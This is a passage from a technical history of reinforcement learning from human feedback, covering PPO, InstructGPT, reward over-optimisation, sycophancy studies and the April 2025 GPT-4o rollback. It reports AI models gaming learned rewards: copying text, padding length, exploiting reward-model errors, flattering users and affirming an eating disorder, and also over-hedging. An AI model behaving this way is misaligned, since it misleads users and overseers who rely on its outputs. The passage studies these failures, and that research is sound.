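and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Because token probabilities multiply, these charges add up to the KL term for the whole output. With β = 0.05, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.6 and the reference model 0.3 costs 0.035. A token that has become less likely than under the reference model earns a small bonus when the policy draws it.

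The value network predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. In the toy case of the Australian capital, ignoring the KL penalty, the correct prediction before any text is 0.4, the policy's mean reward. After "Canberra" it is 0.8, because the policy stops there 60% of the time and gets a reward of 1, and otherwise adds the wrong date and gets 0.5. If the policy generates "Canberra, founded in 1788", the prediction rises by 0.4 at "Canberra", and the final reward of 0.5 is then 0.3 below the prediction.

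PPO usually turns these changes into advantages by generalised advantage estimation. If δ_t is the reward at token t plus the change in the prediction, the advantage of that token is

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95. With the date treated as one token, this gives "Canberra" an advantage of 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.3 = +0.115 and the date an advantage of −0.3, whereas the plain algorithm gave both +0.1. PPO can therefore raise the probability of the right city and lower that of the wrong date after a single draw, provided the value network's predictions are good. At λ = 0, the advantages would depend entirely on the network's predictions from one token to the next. At λ = 1, the predictions would serve only as baselines for the reward the output earned.

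Finally, the optimiser adjusts the policy. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity that PPO maximises, averaged over tokens, as

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. At the first step every ratio is 1, and the gradient is A ∇log π(token), the same as in the plain policy gradient. The clipping matters from the second step on. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't. Lowering the probability of the date from 0.4 to 0.32 helps too, and below 0.32 there is nothing more to gain.

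Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms lets training correct tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose updates for other outputs have pushed "Canberra" down from 0.5 to 0.3, so that its ratio is 0.6. The clipped term is constant there, so its gradient is zero and would not correct the mistake. The unclipped term is smaller, so the minimum selects it, and its gradient pushes the probability back up. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* describes the resulting objective as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one.

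Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio outside the range, but the ratio can still move outside it, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* describes clipping as an approximation to TRPO, an earlier method that needed more computation to constrain each update. Because the ratio starts again at 1 with every batch, many small permitted steps can add up to a large change. The KL penalty, by contrast, measures the distance from the same frozen model throughout the run.

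The value network learns alongside the policy. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) gives its usual loss as the squared difference between its prediction and a target computed from the batch. Stiennon and colleagues started the value network as a copy of the reward model and kept its weights separate from the policy's, because in a shared network the early value updates partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining. This setup takes a lot of memory, since the trainer has to run a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network. Training their 6.7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement took about 320 GPU-days.

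### 2019: A summariser that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of their tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts on Reddit. Reddit users often end a long post with their own summary, marked TL;DR for "too long; didn't read".

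The labellers picked the best of four outputs at a time, so they compared more outputs for each prompt they read. The reward model therefore learned to predict which of the four they would pick. It gave output i the probability e^(r_i) divided by the sum of e^r over all four, which reduces to Bradley–Terry for two outputs.

In an earlier version of the project, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the policy improved and labellers got used to better text. Many ratings also clustered around 7 and 8, so a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by always answering in that range. Because of these problems, the team stopped using ratings.

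Ziegler and colleagues first tested the method without people. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labeller and always chose the most positive continuation. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the policy earned nearly as high a score from the classifier as a policy trained directly on the classifier's scores. Since the true reward was known, they could also estimate the best possible result from the closed form π₀ exp(r/β). PPO was still well below this estimate after two million outputs, but longer training closed most of the gap.

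The style tasks needed very little human data. After training on 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the policy to the original model in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. They also preferred the cheerful policy in 77% of cases to one trained on the Amazon classifier, which had learned to recognise positive reviews rather than what people wanted from a story. The KL penalty was essential for keeping the text coherent, because labellers judged only style. Without it, the policy trained on the classifier produced strings of words like "easily easily easily".

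Summarization was harder, and the results looked better than they were because the policy mostly copied. After it was trained on 60,000 choices, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, and labellers slightly preferred the output of a trivial program that returned the first three sentences. The copying was somewhat selective: the policy's summary began with the post's first three words for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with a greeting or a filler word.

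Copying raised the reward because a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries by each model on each dataset, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. This doesn't explain why they preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, though. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The policy had learned to please the labellers, whose preferences differed from what the researchers wanted. Two researchers agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, where chance alone would give 25%.

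The way Ziegler and colleagues collected the choices made this harder to notice. They sent new outputs to labellers throughout training, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor labeller's choices by the time the checks identified that person. Fresh data did help with summaries, where the policy trained with it beat one trained only on choices between the original model's outputs in about 65% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues decided that future projects should collect choices in large batches and check each batch before training on it.

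"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) reports a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing fluent text while being trained towards what the labellers liked least. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the policy soon produced only such text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a run that was going wrong, as a worker on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord.

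### 2020: Better than the summaries people had written

Stiennon and colleagues began by improving the human data. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, dismissed those who did worst, and sent out comparisons in batches. Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

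The policies had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and both started from models trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate the Reddit users' own summaries. The main test was how often people preferred a policy's summary to the user's, which served as the reference, so perfect imitation would win half the time. The smaller policy, trained on comparisons, won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The larger policy did better still, winning about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

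The correction was necessary because the trained policies had learned to write longer summaries. All the references had between 24 and 48 tokens, and the policies wrote summaries near the top of that range. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and the supervised model of the same size.

These results show that the references were a poor upper limit for summary quality. Labellers rating overall quality from 1 to 7 gave the top mark to 23% of the references, 20% of the larger supervised model's summaries and 45% of the larger trained policy's. Supervised fine-tuning had brought the model close to the quality of its examples, and imitating them further could not improve it much. Supervised fine-tuning gives careless and excellent examples equal weight, and gives an invented fact no more weight than an unusual synonym.

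The references for news articles had worse problems. Labellers gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of the article. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these ratings and found 20 cases where the opening sentences led by at least three points. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed the reader had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, which were not written to stand alone as summaries, so a model that matched them perfectly would have learned their omissions too.

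The experiment can't show whether an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them. Trained labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, but the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes. Stiennon and colleagues recognised that a fair test would pay labellers to write excellent summaries for the same number of hours, but they didn't run one because of the cost. Their results support only the weaker claim that learning from comparisons works better than imitating whatever examples are already available.

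ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, also relied on the references, measuring how many words and phrases a summary shared with its reference. On pairs of summaries from the supervised model, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained on comparisons, which wrote better summaries, ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance, while the reward model's was 62%.

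Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE and the reward model as targets by sampling many summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one that scored highest on each. As the number of samples grew, summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those selected by the reward model. Although people preferred the policies trained on comparisons, those policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models.

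The reward model had learned more than surface features. When someone swapped who did what in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. It was still biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. Such slow gains leave many errors for a policy to exploit, and optimising the policy further against an earlier reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

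### 2022: From summaries to instructions

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost any request a customer might make. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from users of OpenAI's models. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for question answering or classification, so most had no single correct answer to grade against.

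About 40 contractors labelled the data by ranking four to nine outputs for each prompt. The program then split each ranking of K outputs into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. Ranking nine outputs is much quicker than making 36 separate choices, but the resulting pairs are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each output appeared in up to eight pairs and contributed to a separate update each time. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same update, which also saved computation because the reward model had to process each output only once.

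Labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Most of what they had learned therefore carried over to other contractors, though the same company had selected and instructed them all.

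In the best-known result, labellers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training had changed how the model responded to a prompt, and the preference doesn't mean that the smaller model had more knowledge. GPT-3 had been trained to continue text, and an instruction is often followed by more text of the same kind. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote several more requests for stories, while the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT wrote the story.

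Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. Part of this gain came from the supervised stage. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model about 73% of the time, which shows the contribution of the comparisons more clearly. However, the people making these judgements had similar instructions to those who produced the training data. In a more specific check, on tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of outputs and GPT-3 in 41%.

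Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, most of them chosen because they are easy to score automatically. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. These results don't isolate the effect of training on comparisons instead of fixed answers, because the prompts also differed in kind, and even the supervised model, trained without comparisons, beat both. They do show that a model could learn a large range of tasks with known answers and still be poor at what customers asked for.

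Training on comparisons made the model worse at some standard benchmarks. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a sensible continuation, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", and worried that it would give developers a reason to skip the training. A stronger KL penalty was not a good remedy. It cost a lot of reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. They got better results by mixing in ordinary pretraining, which adds

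γ × the mean of log π(x) over pretraining texts x

to the objective, where γ sets how much this term counts. The optimiser then has to keep the original texts likely while it raises the reward. This reduced the losses on all the benchmarks and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, with little effect on labellers' preferences. The model still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. One likely reason for the advantage over a stronger KL penalty is that the penalty applies only to outputs for the training prompts, while the pretraining texts cover much more of what the model had learned.

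Reinforcement learning on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers, money was better spent on human feedback than on training a larger model.

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately, and listed the factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labellers had followed their instruction to reward humility about uncertain things, and that the reward model had learned to score hedging highly in general. They also described whose preferences the model had learned. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, usually only one of them judged each set of outputs, and OpenAI's researchers had written the rules and settled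 the difficult cases.

### 2022: Separate choices for helpfulness and harmlessness

One of those rules put helpfulness first in the training comparisons, even for a potentially harmful request. Deciding when to refuse raised design questions that Ouyang and colleagues left for later. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) addressed these questions at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters.

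Crowdworkers produced two sets of comparisons. In both, a worker talked with a model and saw two possible responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the worker asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The other response then counted as the better one in training. Workers had to interpret "helpful" and "harmful" themselves, but they never had to decide how much helpfulness would make up for a given harm.

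The two goals conflicted strongly. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse on the other than the 50% expected by chance, so it was systematically scoring the wrong response higher, as one would expect if one reward model had learned to favour compliance and the other refusal. Reward models trained on both sets could learn when each goal applied, and the larger ones did better on both sets and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than those trained on the mixture.

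Because workers chose the more harmful response and the conversation continued from it, these conversations got worse as they went on, whereas those in the helpfulness set improved. Workers explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but the data contained few examples of handling a difficult request well. Bai and colleagues thought this had created subtle problems in training and advised others to take it into account. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, kept the human choices for helpfulness but used feedback from an AI model for harmlessness.

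Bai and colleagues also adopted a roughly weekly cycle in which they put the latest policies in front of the crowdworkers, collected new comparisons, and retrained the reward models and policies. The new comparisons covered higher-quality behaviour that earlier ones had missed, much as fresh comparisons had covered new behaviour by Christiano and colleagues' game players. Workers clearly preferred the resulting policies, and a controlled experiment with datasets of equal size showed that the gain did not come only from having more data. The weekly cycle kept the benefit that Ziegler and colleagues had found in fresh comparisons without requiring labellers to respond during a run.

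Workers preferred the final policy's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advised caution about this result because the test was not adversarial and may not represent real tasks.

Bai and colleagues' benchmark results differed from InstructGPT's. Small models got worse at standard tests after training on comparisons, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt had no worked examples and held steady when it did. The larger models improved even on HellaSwag, where InstructGPT had needed the pretraining mixture to recover. The two projects used different models, prompts and training, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. The results are still evidence against the idea that training on preferences always reduces some ability, and Bai and colleagues warned that experiments on small models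 alone would have given the wrong impression.

They also found that, for much of a training run, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence.

The closed-form optimum π₀ exp(r/β) gives one reason to expect this. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Weighting the outputs by exp(r/β) raises the mean reward by s²/β, and the divergence is s²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

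gain in mean reward = s √(2 KL)

so with s = 1, a divergence of 2 buys a gain of 2, and a divergence of 8 buys a gain of 4. Real rewards don't follow an exact bell curve, and PPO doesn't reach the optimum, so this explains the general shape better than the slope. The slope also depends on the method. Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO moved much further from the starting model than picking the best of many samples did, even when the two methods reached the same mean reward and labellers judged the summaries to be about equally good.

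The square-root relation lets a trainer roughly predict how much further a policy must diverge from its initial version to gain more reward. But that reward is only the reward model's score. Bai and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model built from half of their comparisons, then scored its outputs with a second reward model built from the other half. The two models' scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the second model.

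## 2022–2026: What goes wrong when the learned reward is pushed too far

In Bai and colleagues' test, the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model used to train it, and the second reward model had different errors. Every reward model fitted to a finite set of comparisons has errors. They do little harm while the policy's outputs resemble those people compared. But training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including outputs the reward model overrates.

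Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways in which this can happen. In the mildest, the reward model's score is the true quality plus an unrelated random error. If both follow bell curves, an output that scores x above average is better than average by only

x × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of any gain in the score is real, so a higher score still means a better output on average.

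Quality can fall once the policy leaves the range of texts that people compared. If the longer answer won most comparisons, and no answer was longer than 300 words, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The comparisons don't correct this, because nobody saw a rambling answer of 3,000 words. A policy that keeps adding words will keep gaining reward long after its answers have started to get worse. This is called over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

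### An experiment with an artificial judge

Finding where quality peaks requires measuring the true quality of outputs at many points in training, which would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They used it to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

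They optimised using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n selection, which samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Selection does not change the policy's weights, but the selected outputs follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

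best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast the errors reduce it. Both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, not by deriving them. They chose the one for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes.

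The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × d. The table uses invented coefficients, with a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement |
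|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | out of reach | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 12 | 144 | out of reach | – | 1.24 |

In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Two methods that reach the same KL therefore haven't necessarily optimised by the same amount. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

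Larger reward models held up better. Under reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in b matter a lot. In the invented example, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.18 raises the peak from 1.48 to 1.86. Training on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made almost no difference, but using 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped.

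Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for a policy capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

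One of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows both the effect and a weakness of the experiment. From 10 samples, a small proxy chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it chose a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model has errors of its own, and since it belongs to the same family of models as the proxies, they may share some of these errors, which the curves would not show.

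### How much reward a KL budget can buy

Bai and colleagues had found that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. In 2026, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out exactly how much reward the best possible policy gains. The derivation is short. For the optimum q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

log( q(y)/π₀(y) ) = r(y)/β − log Z

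Average both sides over outputs from q, then over outputs from π₀, and subtract. The term log Z cancels, which leaves

gain in mean reward = β × [ KL(q ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ q) ]

In the toy case of the Australian capital with β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.345 and 0.382. Half their sum is 0.363, which equals the rise in mean reward from 0.4 to 0.763.

When the rewards follow a bell curve, the two divergences are equal and the exact formula reduces to the square-root rule. For other distributions, the rule can overstate what is possible. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that this disproves the rule, which is too strong because the rule still holds for the bell curve. With the exact formula, a developer can estimate the whole trade-off between reward and KL before any training, usually from fewer than a thousand outputs of the starting model per prompt.

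On summarisation and on safe answers to harmful prompts, best-of-n selection came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after a long search for good settings. This doesn't make best-of-n safer, because the limit concerns the reward being optimised. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n raised the learned reward with less KL than reinforcement learning did, but the gold-standard reward also peaked and declined at a lower KL.

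Under the same theory, if the reward model overrates an output by 1 point, the optimal policy multiplies that output's probability by an extra e^(1/β) relative to outputs scored correctly. This factor is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The useful size of the KL budget depends on the number of comparisons, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, each text's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M texts. The comparisons give no information about other texts, so the policy can do no better than pick the best suitable text among those compared. The best of m draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which grows very slowly, from 3.7σ for a thousand texts to 5.3σ for a million. The gain is therefore roughly proportional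 to √(min(log M, KL)), and a KL budget much above log M adds errors without further gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 80% for one in √M. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The trend held when noise reversed a third of the labels. But the researchers only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, and no people judged the results.

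### Length and flattery

The gold model's choices were consistent with its own scoring. People, however, can prefer an output for reasons that don't make it better, and then even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly gives a flawed reward.

Excessive length is a common failure. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the policy can then pad its answers without adding information. In InstructGPT-style experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had favoured length more than the labellers did, so some of the bias arose in fitting the model.

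Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, comes more directly from the comparisons. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in the helpfulness comparisons published by Bai and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

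All else being equal, people more often chose the response that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the most predictive of their choices. They also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can turn a slight preference in the data into a habit. A preference of 56% to 44% is a difference of 0.24 in Bradley–Terry score, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 11.

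Sharma and colleagues also took 266 common misconceptions and compared responses that corrected the user with well-written ones that agreed. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeable response above a bare correction 95% of the time, which may partly be because the bare corrections lacked detail. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more comparisons from the same people wouldn't fix the problem.

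It is less clear whether training on comparisons causes sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to the user's stated tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. Yet using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced some kinds of sycophancy, perhaps because the reward model also gave truthful responses higher scores. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after pretraining alone, but present in every model with further training. That further training includes supervised fine-tuning, so comparisons are only one possible cause.

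### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of such a failure in a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the updated model praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger.

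OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update that made its model more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

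OpenAI didn't catch the problem before release because none of its tests measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released the update. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so people's approval was part of both the training signal and the test. Bansal and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem when they trained and evaluated with the same kind of judgement.

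On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

### Which failures belong to comparisons

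A thumbs-up rates a single output, so the GPT-4o failure was not specific to comparisons. People's wish to be agreed with affects both ratings and comparisons, and someone who can't tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth will misjudge it in either format. Over-optimisation is even more general, because the formula for selecting on random error applies wherever the score came from, and policies also exploit rule-based checkers and language models that act as judges.

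One weakness does come from comparisons. If every judge prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so nothing in the data limits the gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the reward model's error can therefore grow without bound even when the loss is as low as possible. They suggest recording which answer each judge prefers and how strongly.

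### Remedies

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it does not make the learned reward more accurate. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so a stronger penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping earlier. At a given KL, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers caution that other training settings might change this result.

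Either way, the developer has to decide where to stop, and the reward model's own score doesn't show where because it keeps rising. A second reward model trained on other comparisons, like Bai and colleagues', gives some warning. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests raising the KL budget in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3. For best-of-n selection, that means roughly ten times as many samples. PPO uses KL less efficiently, so the same figure may not suit it.

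Another remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are random and average out to zero, the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for n models, so four times as many models halve the bound. The assumption fails for biases that all the models learn from the same people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But the policy could still exploit errors that every member shared.

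Length correction adjusts the objective for the length of the output, which removes one known bias but leaves others that the policy can exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested it on methods that train the policy directly on pairs, without a separate reward model. These methods over-optimise too, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits their win rates well. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

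Collecting fresh comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had already done, deals with the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that if training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. In the invented example, splitting the run to d = 7.4 into two rounds would raise the result from 1.48 to 2.50. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as reliable around the new policy as the first one was around the old policy, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Bai and colleagues' controlled experiment supports the direction of the effect.

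Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for the reward model's errors before they can mislead a policy in training. Their method, REFORM, starts with the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model is most confident. For each prompt, it generates a new good answer from a policy trained on the preferences, but at every step it picks one of the policy's likely tokens that lowers the reward. If the finished answer scores below the pair's rejected answer, the reward model has made an error. REFORM finds bad answers with high scores in the same way, using a policy trained on reversed preferences. It then adds the corrected pairs to the training data, increasing it by about 10%, and retrains the reward model.

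On two datasets about harmful and harmless answers, the new reward models were on average less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words, though slightly more easily by capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so those drops could be due to chance. The method relies on the two policies to write answers that really are good or bad, and no person checked the new pairs before training. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest sending them to human judges, so that people spend their time on the cases the reward model gets wrong.

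## 2023–2025: Learning from pairs without a reward model

The InstructGPT recipe uses most of its computing resources after the comparisons have been collected. PPO needs four networks in memory, and the policy has to generate new outputs throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can skip both the reward model and the sampling, and train the policy directly on the pairs with an ordinary supervised loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the earlier objective, mean reward minus a KL penalty, and uses the known formula for its optimum.

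### From the optimum to a loss

The best policy for a reward r is π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z

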